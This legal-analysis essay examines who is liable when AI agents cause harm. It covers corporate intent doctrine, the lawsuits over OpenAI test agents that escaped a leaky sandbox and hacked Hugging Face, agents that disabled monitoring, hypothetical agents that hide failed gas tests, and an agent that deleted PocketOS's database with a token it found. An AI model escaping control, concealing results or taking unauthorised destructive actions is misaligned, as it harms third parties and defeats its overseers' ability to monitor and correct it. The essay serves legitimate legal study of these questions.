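A company has no mind either, yet American courts have convicted companies for more than a century. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), employees responsible for the railroad's freight traffic had paid illegal rebates to companies that shipped sugar. The railroad argued that punishing it would punish innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, reasoning that because a company acts and profits through its employees, it can be held responsible for their knowledge and purposes.

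Federal courts now apply this rule to most crimes that an employee commits within the scope of employment and at least partly to benefit the company. The company can usually be convicted even if its policies forbid the conduct. So if the salesman steals the bid, his intent counts as the office-supply company's intent, even though his managers had forbidden the theft and he lied to them.

Mukherjee and Chang note that the 1909 rule depends on attributing a guilty human's state of mind to the company. If the AI sales agent steals the bid, there is no human intent to attribute. A company that replaces its salesman with software is therefore less exposed to criminal charges, even if the software breaks into competitors' computers just as often as he did. I see no good reason for criminal law to reward that choice.

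Prosecutors can sometimes combine what several employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court approved a jury instruction that a bank knows the sum of what its employees know, reasoning that companies divide information among departments. At OpenAI, different staff dealt with the two earlier incidents, and together they knew that the sandbox leaked. But their combined knowledge of a leak doesn't amount to an intention to enter Hugging Face.

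English law has traditionally been narrower, because prosecutors have had to find the guilty mind among a company's most senior people. Krook prefers an Australian approach called systems intentionality, under which courts find a company's state of mind in its policies and practices. In *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), a civil case, Australia's High Court ruled against a college that had removed enrolment checks despite knowing that unsuitable students might sign up and run into debt. Krook would similarly treat an AI company with poor testing and weak safety standards as reckless. This would help a prosecutor who can't find one responsible manager, but only for offences for which recklessness is enough.

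### Looking for intent in the machine

Daniel Gervais and John Nay would infer an AI system's intent from its function and conduct. Juries already infer people's intent in a similar way because they can't observe it directly. A jury would infer from the old password and the deleted copy that the salesman meant to steal the bid and hide the theft, and the AI sales agent leaves the same evidence.

The inference may show that the agent acted purposefully, but the prosecutor still needs a defendant. A legislature could allow the company that runs the agent to be charged by attributing the agent's functional intent to the company, as the 1909 rule does with an employee's intent. One objection is that this would convict a company in which no human did wrong. But under the existing rule, a company can already be guilty when its only wrongdoer is a salesman who deceived everybody else. A harder objection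 is that the salesman deserved blame, while it is disputed whether an AI agent can deserve it.

Mukherjee and Chang reject legal personhood for AI and use the machine only as evidence about people. Under their proposal, called operational agency, a court would examine three observable features of the system:

- Its goals, as evidence of what its makers intended. If a developer rewards a model for getting around copyright protections, that suggests an intent to infringe. Rewarding it for keeping users engaged at any cost suggests recklessness or negligence.
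- Its predictions, as evidence of what its makers could foresee. These include warnings and risk scores in its logs, and what it learned from its training data.
- Its safeguards, as evidence of how much care its makers took.

The court would then draw a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved and trace how each contributed to the harm.

The method would produce useful evidence about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave the agents the goal of passing hacking tests, lowered their safeguards and resumed testing after two warnings. These facts are relevant to whether humans were reckless.

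The method is less reliable as evidence of intent. Mukherjee and Chang describe a system's goal as the encoded will of its human creators, but a scheming system by definition pursues a goal they did not intend. Rewarding agents for high scores doesn't show that anyone wanted them to steal the answers.

In a criminal trial, a language model's training data should not count as its developer's knowledge. The data describes practically every kind of fraud, so every developer would be treated as having foreseen practically any fraud its model committed. A warning in a log is better evidence, but if nobody read it, it shows only what the company should have known. That isn't enough for recklessness, which requires a person who was actually aware of the risk.

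### Is nobody responsible for a misaligned agent's crime?

Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people online to register the company and hold meetings. The user is horrified. Krook concludes that the user isn't liable because she intended no crime, the developer isn't liable because it didn't foresee one, and the agent can't be held liable. Only a hired person who knew about the scheme could be guilty.

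Krook considers the liability of four parties in each of five scenarios. Only one of the 20 results is a clear case of liability, where a user orders a crime. Ten depend on negligence or on what someone knew or intended, and in the other nine the party escapes liability.

The conclusion about the misaligned agent assumes that the developer didn't foresee the crime. This is doubtful as a general rule, since Krook's own examples include an Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency during training without being asked to. Krook does consider recklessness when a user tricks a model into helping with a crime, and suggests that tests or audits might show what the developer knew. The same evidence could exist when the model misbehaves on its own, but Krook doesn't consider recklessness in that case.

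Prosecutors have already won convictions over harm that a machine caused and no human wanted. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Mukherjee and Chang recount that prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but charged the safety driver, who had been distracted. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, which in Arizona requires recklessness. Mukherjee and Chang fear that cases like this put the blame on whichever human is nearest, however little control that person had.

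A scheming system makes it harder to blame the nearest human. The Uber driver could have watched the road, but a baker who reads a false record of a working gas sensor has been deceived. People who knew that the agent falsified records and still let bakers rely on those records are more likely to have been reckless.

Suppose an executive at the equipment firm saw the AI company's test results, rejected the $30 safety valve to save money, and a customer died in a fire. She should have expected about two fires a year across 10,000 bakeries, based on the earlier figures. Her lawyer would argue that the risk was not substantial because it was only one in 5,000 a year at any one bakery. The prosecutor would answer that she exposed all 10,000 bakeries to that risk and could have removed most of it for $30 each. A jury could reasonably convict her of manslaughter, although it might hesitate to find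 a gross departure from normal behaviour if other firms sold ovens without the valve.

The table assumes that tests had shown a manager or executive four failures in 1,000 and that she went ahead without good reason.

| What the agent did | Possible offence | Usual mental element | Could she be guilty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged a receipt | Fraud | Intent to deceive or defraud | Probably not |
| Copied a rival's bid | Unauthorised access to a computer | Intent | Probably not |
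| Hid a failed gas test, endangering customers | Reckless endangerment | Recklessness | Yes, if the risk was substantial |
| Hid a failed gas test, killing a customer | Manslaughter | Recklessness | Yes, if the risk was substantial |

Krook's conclusion therefore holds for most fraud and hacking, the crimes that scheming agents have come closest to committing, but not for some deaths and injuries, where a human who knew enough can be guilty without wanting the harm. If the developer had tested carefully and found nothing, nobody would be guilty of any of these offences. That may frustrate the victim's family, but nobody would deserve to be punished.

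### Proposals for new crimes

Krook would create offences that don't require intent. Users and hired humans would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers for large-scale harm to society, much as chemical companies can be guilty of polluting a river without meaning to. Deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards would also become a crime. The pollution comparison is fair for a company that profits from a known danger, but strict liability is harsher on a small business that rents an agent and can't inspect it.

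Liu reports that at the Senate hearing, Ohm asked Congress to consider strict liability when an AI agent injures or kills someone or damages critical infrastructure. A law limited to those harms might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of the Republican Party and with the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

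At a House hearing on 2 December, Democrats called for new safeguards, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws (Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Stricter enforcement would catch more users who order an agent to break into a computer, but it would do little about an agent that breaks in on its own, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies only if a person or company intended the access.

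## What must the courts decide in the cases over the Hugging Face attack?

Two civil lawsuits in San Francisco seek to hold OpenAI responsible for its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, filed the first on 29 September. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the second on 16 November. No court appears to have ruled on the merits of either case by early December, so the accusations are unproven.

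Hugging Face has joined neither suit. It could bring its own, because section 502 of California's Penal Code lets the owner of a hacked computer sue for damages, generally within three years of discovering the damage. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that his group sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not acting. He attributed its inaction to "structural reasons".

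### Can a nonprofit that nobody hacked sue?

LASST can't sue directly under section 502 because the agents didn't enter its computers. It relies instead on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Plaintiffs can use this law to enforce other laws, including criminal statutes. Private plaintiffs can't get damages under it, and LASST asks only for court orders and its lawyers' fees.

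LASST must still show that it lost money or property because of what OpenAI did. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint says LASST's staff put aside other projects and spent dozens of hours explaining the attack to regulators, advocacy groups and the public.

This argument has some support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which a doctors' association had spent at least 200 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referrals. California's Supreme Court held that this could count as lost money or property if the association was responding to a threat to its mission and not just preparing to sue. OpenAI could answer that explaining AI incidents is LASST's ordinary work, so LASST lost no money or property by responding to the attack. A judge may have to consider what LASST's staff would otherwise have done with the time they spent on it.

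LASST would have a harder time in federal court. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that an organisation can't gain the right to sue by spending money to research and oppose what the defendant does. The same question could arise in the November suit by Irreplaceable Education Fund and its allies, in which LASST is one of the plaintiffs' lawyers. If a judge dismissed either case on this ground, the judge wouldn't decide whether a developer is responsible for its agents' hacking.

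### Can a company "knowingly" cause access it didn't know about?

Section 502 applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer. LASST alleges that OpenAI did this, took data and introduced a "computer contaminant", a legal term that covers malicious code. Although section 502 creates crimes, LASST would only have to meet the civil standard of proof, and a win wouldn't convict OpenAI of a crime.

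Who caused the access is the easier question for LASST. OpenAI built the agents, ran them and set their tasks. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST blames the company for disabling safeguards against hacking and giving the agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended. LASST also cites Civil Code section 1714.46, which stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. But the section covers AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, and OpenAI may argue that LASST's lost hours aren't that kind of harm.

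The section also doesn't remove the word "knowingly" from the hacking law. Suppose a man's dog has twice got through a hole in his fence. He saw it in the street both times and left the hole open. One night, while he is asleep, the dog gets into a neighbour's kitchen and eats her dinner. Whether he knowingly caused the dog to enter depends on what he had to know:

- If he had to know that the dog was in that kitchen, he didn't. On this reading OpenAI wins, unless LASST can show that somebody there knew about the attack while it was happening.
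- If he had to know that the dog was getting into people's houses, seeing it in the street isn't enough. OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet in May and June, but LASST would need evidence that somebody had noticed an intrusion.
- If he only had to know that he owned a dog that could get out, LASST wins easily. But so would almost anyone suing over a program that entered a computer unexpectedly.

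California's Penal Code defines "knowingly" as knowledge of the facts that make an act an offence. This definition probably rules out the third reading. OpenAI has a good defence under the other two unless new evidence emerges.

According to Lotz, LASST alleges in the alternative that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court described a wilfully blind person as someone who believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it.

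The complaint's timeline, as Bot Mutiny recounts it, gives this argument some support. The agents seized administrator control of a shared software store on 26 June. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later, and the agents then quickly built a new message board. OpenAI's staff therefore had good reason to check where the agents were going, but their failure to check may only have been careless. An email telling colleagues not to open the logs until the tests had finished would be much better evidence of wilful blindness.

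LASST could also rely on what the agents wrote. The complaint quotes one that called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". But the rule that attributes an employee's knowledge to the employer assumes that the employee is a person. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal appeals court called an AI assistant a tool. That ruling doesn't bind a California court interpreting California's hacking law. Its reasoning would help LASST by treating the agents' access as OpenAI's access, but it would also hurt LASST because tools have no knowledge that a court could attribute to OpenAI.

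LASST's claim that OpenAI acted unfairly avoids this difficulty, because a practice can be unfair even if the company didn't know about a particular break-in. LASST argues in its complaint that OpenAI makes outsiders bear the harm from its unsafe decisions. California courts disagree about how to judge unfairness, but some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness. OpenAI could say that it has to measure how well models can hack before it releases them. That is a good reason to run the tests, but not to resume them in a sandbox that had already leaked.

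### What would LASST's injunction change?

LASST wants an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. The order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. A company that disobeys an injunction can face penalties for contempt of court.

The proposed order largely repeats the hacking law, including the word "knowingly". If agents escaped next year without anyone at OpenAI noticing, the company could say it had broken neither the law nor the order. Judges are also wary of injunctions that only tell a defendant to obey the law. Whitmer told Axios that he hopes an injunction would lead OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models. An order to keep hacking tests on computers with no route to the internet would change this more directly, but the judge would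 then have to supervise engineering decisions.

LASST must also show that the hacking is likely to happen again. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that the complaint lists other attacks that came to light after July, including a May attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and attacks on Australian government websites. OpenAI says it has taken "a series of actions" since the Hugging Face attack and calls the suit "completely without merit".

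### Does California have to prove less?

Bonta can enforce the Unfair Competition Law without showing that the state lost anything. He is also suing for public nuisance, which means an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a whole community or a large number of people.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by promising robust monitoring and secure sandboxes while breaking its own internal policies. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to show that the promises were likely to deceive people, but not that OpenAI meant to. A court could therefore rule against the company over its promises without deciding who was responsible for the break-in.

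The nuisance claim concerns the danger itself. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court held three companies responsible for lead paint in older homes because they or their predecessors had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. The state had to prove that they knew about the hazard, but not that they knew which children it would poison. By the same reasoning, Bonta would need to show that OpenAI knew its testing was dangerous, which is much easier than showing that it knew its agents were inside Hugging Face.

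It will be harder to show that the danger affects the public at large, because the July attack mainly hit one company. According to the complaint, the next escape could endanger any product or service that uses a computer or the internet. A judge may worry that accepting this argument would turn many careless software companies into public nuisances. Oklahoma's Supreme Court had a similar concern in 2021, when it refused to hold Johnson & Johnson liable under nuisance law for its marketing of opioids, though its decision doesn't bind California courts.

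### Was the attack foreseeable?

The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources.

Whether OpenAI ignored a sign or missed it could decide LASST's hacking claim, because a company that ignores a sign may be wilfully blind, while one that misses it is only careless. California's claims may succeed either way. OpenAI's statement that it learned of the attack days later is its best defence in LASST's case, but California's complaint uses the statement as evidence of poor monitoring.

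The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. If accurate, this is good evidence that agents will escape again. How strongly it shows that the July attack was foreseeable depends on how many of the incidents OpenAI had noticed before the attack. Earlier incidents that it found only afterwards, by searching old logs, would show that it monitored its agents badly, but not that it had been warned. It also matters whether "lost control" means that an agent opened a forbidden web page or that it broke into a company.

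Boone reports that the suit cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI might argue that it can't be blamed for missing what its agents concealed. That argument will be weaker in any case about an attack after October, because by then OpenAI knew its agents could disable monitoring and couldn't assume that a lack of alerts meant nothing was wrong.

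### Is OpenAI being singled out?

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI lab has identified. There is some truth in this, since Anthropic's models also broke into real companies during tests. METR has told Congress that many leading developers mainly use other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or rely on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

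But a company can be careless even if its competitors are equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand ruled against the owner of two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios and so missed the weather warnings. Hand held that the tugs should have had radios, even if most owners didn't provide them. OpenAI's reply may also help the state, because a danger that every major lab has identified is hard to call unforeseeable.

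The reply is more persuasive as an objection to the remedy. An order that binds only OpenAI would leave its competitors free to run the same tests with the same weaknesses. California could sue them too, but a new law would cover them all at once.

### What could California win?

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000 per defendant, a very small sum for OpenAI.

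The total could be much larger if the court counted misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. The trial judge had counted each deceptive communication separately. If OpenAI had sent a misleading promise about safety to a million Californians, and each copy counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

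Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he calls risky, compensate those who lost money because of them, and change how it operates.

The suit may also produce better evidence about the attack. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and published detailed reports. If the case goes ahead, the judge can order the company to hand over internal messages and logs. Those records could show whether staff knew more than OpenAI has disclosed, and that evidence would also help LASST.

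### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers over potential dangers to consumers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). An investigation is not an accusation that any of them broke the law.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, holds the human operators of "rogue" AI accountable, not the tools, according to Bolt (2026) in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*. This position would prevent OpenAI from blaming its agents, but the FTC would still have to show that the company broke a law.

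The FTC enforces a law against unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The company doesn't have to intend the harm. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), an appeals court let the FTC sue a hotel group whose poor security had allegedly allowed criminals to steal guests' payment details. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan argues that consumer protection law covers what autonomous agents do, while criminal hacking laws may not reach as far.

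The Hugging Face attack isn't an ideal case for the FTC, because the main victim was a company and there was no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets. The FTC might do better to challenge what developers told customers about safety. It generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the law against unfair and deceptive practices, so the most likely result is an order, with penalties if the company later breaks it.

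In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson dissented from a settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He objected to penalising a developer merely because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool. This is compatible with his later position, since in both cases he treats the AI as a tool and holds whoever uses it responsible. In July that was OpenAI, which was using its own agents. But if the office-supply company's sales agent steals a rival's bid, that company would be responsible first under Ferguson's principle, and he would need a further reason to blame the developer.

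The investigation also matters to shareholders. Anthropic, which went public in November, has warned investors that the law on liability for AI agents is unsettled. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) reports that the company believes the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves if their shares fall, so the warning isn't an admission that Anthropic would be liable. But the company would find it awkward to say later that nobody could have expected a liability claim.

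### Could Sam Altman be personally liable?

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, several weeks before the attack. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that the complaint has ten counts, including four for deceptive and unfair trade practices and two for negligence. The complaint accuses Altman of "reckless and willful conduct". It mainly concerns harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused its users. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state wants OpenAI to stop describing ChatGPT as safe.

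On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction against developing new models without independent oversight. To get one, a plaintiff generally has to show that it is likely to win and that waiting for a trial would cause harm that money can't repair. Uthmeier would also have to explain why a case about a chatbot already on sale justifies restricting models that OpenAI hasn't released.

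A chief executive isn't personally liable just because the company broke the law. In *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008), a Florida appeal court held that an individual can be liable under the state's deceptive practices law if he directly participated in the wrongdoing. Altman participated directly if he himself made misleading statements about ChatGPT's safety. The Florida Attorney General also alleges that he and OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. To hold him liable for negligence, the state would need evidence that he knew of those warnings and took part in the decisions to disregard them.

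Even if Florida proved this, it wouldn't make Altman responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. A plaintiff would have to connect him to the tests, for example with a message showing that he knew agents had escaped in June and wanted the work to continue. The people most at risk from such a claim may be less senior. At the AI company whose model forged the bakery's receipt, the manager who read the test results and approved the release would be at greater legal risk than a chief executive who never saw them.

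Neither San Francisco suit names an executive so far. But California's complaint lists 100 unidentified "Doe" defendants, and state procedure allows Bonta to substitute real names if the evidence leads to particular people.

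## How is the loss divided among developer, deployer, user and victim?

In the bakery example, a customer was burned after the oven agent recorded a false pass. Suppose a baker had told everyone to leave, but she ran back in for her bicycle, and her losses came to $100,000. She sues the equipment firm, which deployed the agent, and the AI company, which developed the model. The bakery, which used the agent, did nothing wrong. If the jury finds both companies careless, it must decide how much of the loss each company and the customer should bear.

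### From percentages to dollars

Most American states use comparative fault, under which jurors assign each party a percentage of the fault and the victim's compensation is reduced by her own share. If the customer loses $100,000 and is 20% at fault, she can recover $80,000. Many of these states also bar her from recovering anything if her share reaches a threshold, usually 50% or 51%. Maryland and a few other states keep the older rule of contributory negligence, which bars recovery if she is even 1% at fault.

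States also differ on what each defendant owes. Under several liability, each pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect the whole $80,000 from either company, and a company that pays more than its share can seek the excess from the other through a claim called contribution.

The difference matters most when one defendant can't pay. Suppose the equipment firm is 60% at fault and the AI company 20%, and the firm is bankrupt. Under several liability, the customer receives only the AI company's $20,000. Under joint and several liability, the AI company pays all $80,000 and can't collect the $60,000 the firm owes it in contribution. Some states instead divide the insolvent party's share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. The customer and the AI company are equally at fault, so each would bear $30,000 of the firm's share, and she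 would receive $50,000.

Some states combine these rules. In California, defendants are generally jointly liable for a victim's medical bills and lost earnings, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. In other states, a defendant has to pay the other defendants' shares only if its own fault passes some threshold. The European Union's new product liability directive makes companies jointly and severally liable when more than one is liable for the same damage.

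### What happens to the AI's share?

Jurors may feel that the agent deserves part of the blame, but the law doesn't let them assign it any. Suppose that, if allowed, they would assign 40% of the fault to the equipment firm and 20% each to the AI company, the customer and the agent. How much she receives depends on who bears the agent's 20%. The table assumes that both companies can pay.

| | Passed to the equipment firm | Spread over everyone in proportion | Lost |
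|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment firm pays | $60,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| AI company pays | $20,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 |
| Customer receives | $80,000 | $75,000 | $60,000 |

The argument for passing the share to the firm comes from the law on employees, under which a vicariously liable employer takes on the employee's whole share. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, a November 2026 study of mock jurors, cites a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), in which the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the 64% total crossed the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. Courts haven't settled whether this reasoning extends to AI agents. It also doesn't explain why the equipment firm should take the whole share if the false pass came from how the AI company trained its model.

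Many courts spread a bankrupt defendant's share among the other parties at fault, including the plaintiff. But the agent is a product that the two companies built and sold, and the customer had no part in that. Spreading the agent's share costs her $5,000, and it could cost her the whole award in a state that bars recovery by anyone 50% or more at fault. If the jurors had put 40% on her, 30% on the firm, 10% on the AI company and 20% on the agent, spreading the agent's share would raise hers to exactly 50%. She would receive nothing, instead of the $60,000 she would get if the firm took the agent's share.

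If a court treated the AI agent like an absent wrongdoer, the agent's share of the damages could go unpaid. Some states let jurors assign fault to someone who isn't in court, such as a thief the police never caught, and under several liability nobody pays that person's share. The companies would like this result, but they would have to overcome the objection that the agent isn't a person. In California, they would also face a statute that stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy.

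### Where mock jurors put it

Real verdicts can't show what happens to blame that jurors would have given an AI system. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* therefore tested 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree, whom the researchers recruited online. Each participant judged two of four stories in which a victim loses $100,000 and sues both the user of an AI system and the company that developed and deployed it:

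- A scammer uses a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping.
- A man with a kidney condition follows an AI diet plan and a friend's advice to fast.
- An AI system reproduces an unpublished novel that an editor uploaded.
- An AI system deletes a shop's records while fixing a restaurant's website on a shared server.

Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the AI couldn't bear fault and asked them to divide it again among the other three. In a final round, participants learned how their percentages would affect the payments and could change their answers.

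Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. The AI received some fault in 25% of all valid answers. The rate was 40% for the leaked novel and 37% for the deleted records, but 16% for the fake kidnapping and 10% for the diet, where the researchers had removed the company's system from the chain of causes. The study reports no average share for the AI. One participant gave it 2% of the fault for the leaked novel, another gave it 65% for the deleted records, and two answers gave it all the fault.

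In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share then went to someone other than the company. That part went to the user alone in 31 answers, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. Much of this was rescaling, as in the middle column of the table above. But in 26 of the 95 answers that the researchers could test, the victim or the user took on more blame than rescaling would explain.

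Three participants had each assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked novel to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One then gave the AI's whole share to the company, and another rescaled the shares. The third cut the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25%. The third participant's change would cost the victim $15,000, although the participant had learned nothing new about what the victim did.

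Rules that bar recovery hardly affected the verdicts. Participants who had learned of such a rule, either contributory negligence or a 50% bar, gave 127 valid answers in the final round. The victim's share crossed the rule's threshold for recovery in only five of them, four times in the victim's favour and once against. One participant cut the victim's share from 50% to 49% but repeated the same reasons. Contributory negligence raised the proportion of answers that would let the victim recover by an estimated 2.2 percentage points and the 50% bar by an estimated 4.7, but neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero.

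This is weak evidence that jurors ignore such rules. The data are compatible with an effect of up to 12.5 points for the 50% bar. The test of contributory negligence was even weaker, because few participants had given the victim a share small enough to reduce easily to zero. The study also cites Eli Best and John Donohue, who found in 2012 that real juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in states with a 51% bar than in states without one. Other differences between the states could explain that result, but real jurors may respond to these rules more than the experiment suggests.

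The researchers propose making deployers and users who are careless with generative AI jointly and severally liable. This would protect a victim when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victim.

### Misuse and misalignment

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in the UK and the US about an AI system that hacks hundreds of bank accounts. The first of their five experiments had 50 participants and the others about 160 each. Participants rated how far each party had caused the loss, how much blame it deserved, how well it could have foreseen the outcome, and how likely the loss would have been without it. They gave each rating separately on a scale from 0 to 100, so the scores are not shares of a fixed total.

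| What happened | Blame for user | Blame for AI | Blame for developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User ordered the hack | 87 | 47 | Not in the story |
| User asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
| AI chose both the goal and the hack | 49 | 73 | Not in the story |
| User ordered the hack and the developer had ignored a test result | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asked for money, the AI chose to hack and the developer had tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |

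The ratings for causation followed a similar pattern. When the user ordered the hack, participants rated him 82 and the AI 62. When he only asked for money, they rated him 51 and the AI 80. An AI that also chose its own goal, in order to gain more influence, got about the same ratings as one that chose only the method.

People judged humans more harshly than AI systems in the same role. The experimenters swapped the roles so that an AI gave a man instructions. When the AI ordered him to hack the bank and he did, he scored 87 for blame and the AI scored 57. When the AI told him only to make money and he decided to hack the bank, he scored 94 and the AI scored 26.

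The developer received nearly the same blame whether it had ignored a worrying test result or had tested too little. This suggests a company can't count on jurors to forgive it for inadequate testing. But the two stories also differed in whether the user was malicious, so they don't isolate the effect of testing.

Adding the developer to the story in which the AI chose to hack reduced the user's blame from 50 to 36, even though the user also left the AI unattended in this version. The AI's blame didn't change significantly. In another experiment, describing the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its instructions, reduced the user's blame to 28. A user's lawyer would therefore want to tell jurors about every supplier and component.

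Carro and Lagnado argue that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because people still hold humans responsible when an AI chooses to do harm. But this doesn't show that those humans deserve the blame.

Neither study can predict what a real jury would do. Participants read short accounts in which the main facts were settled, and answered alone. Real jurors hear lawyers and experts dispute the facts, and must reach a verdict together. Nobody first invites them to blame the AI. The AI didn't hide what it was doing in any of the accounts. In the mock-juror study, one company was both developer and deployer, so the results can't show how jurors would divide fault between the two.

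### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the live copy that its customers relied on. PocketOS was using Anysphere's coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The cloud host Railway stored the data.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane says the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a login credential and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single command, which erased the database and its backups in nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived at rental businesses that had no record of who they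 were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway's employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company later recovered all the data. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, so the deletion was unauthorised. But neither account describes any concealment, and the agent admitted what it had done when Crane asked, so there is no evidence that it was scheming.

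Crane blames Anysphere for advertising safeguards that didn't work. He blames Railway for carrying out the command without asking for confirmation and for keeping backups on the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab concedes that users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's website, while the route the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added a delay to that route.

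The two accounts conflict over the token, which PocketOS had created to manage web addresses. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. If he is right, a jury could assign some fault to PocketOS for creating such a powerful token, and more to Railway for making that the easiest choice. PocketOS also left the token where the agent could find it. Anthropic's share is hardest to judge, because neither account shows how often its model took such risks or what the company knew about them.

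### How contracts move the loss

A jury might never divide this loss, because suppliers' contracts often do so in advance. Anysphere's *Terms of Service* include a disclaimer that customers accept all the risks, including data loss, of letting Cursor run code automatically. They also cap Anysphere's liability to a customer at the fees that customer paid in the previous six months or $100, whichever is greater. A business that paid $200 a month and lost $100,000 could recover at most $1,200. Finally, an indemnity requires the customer to cover Anysphere's losses from certain claims, such as those arising from the customer's misuse of the service.

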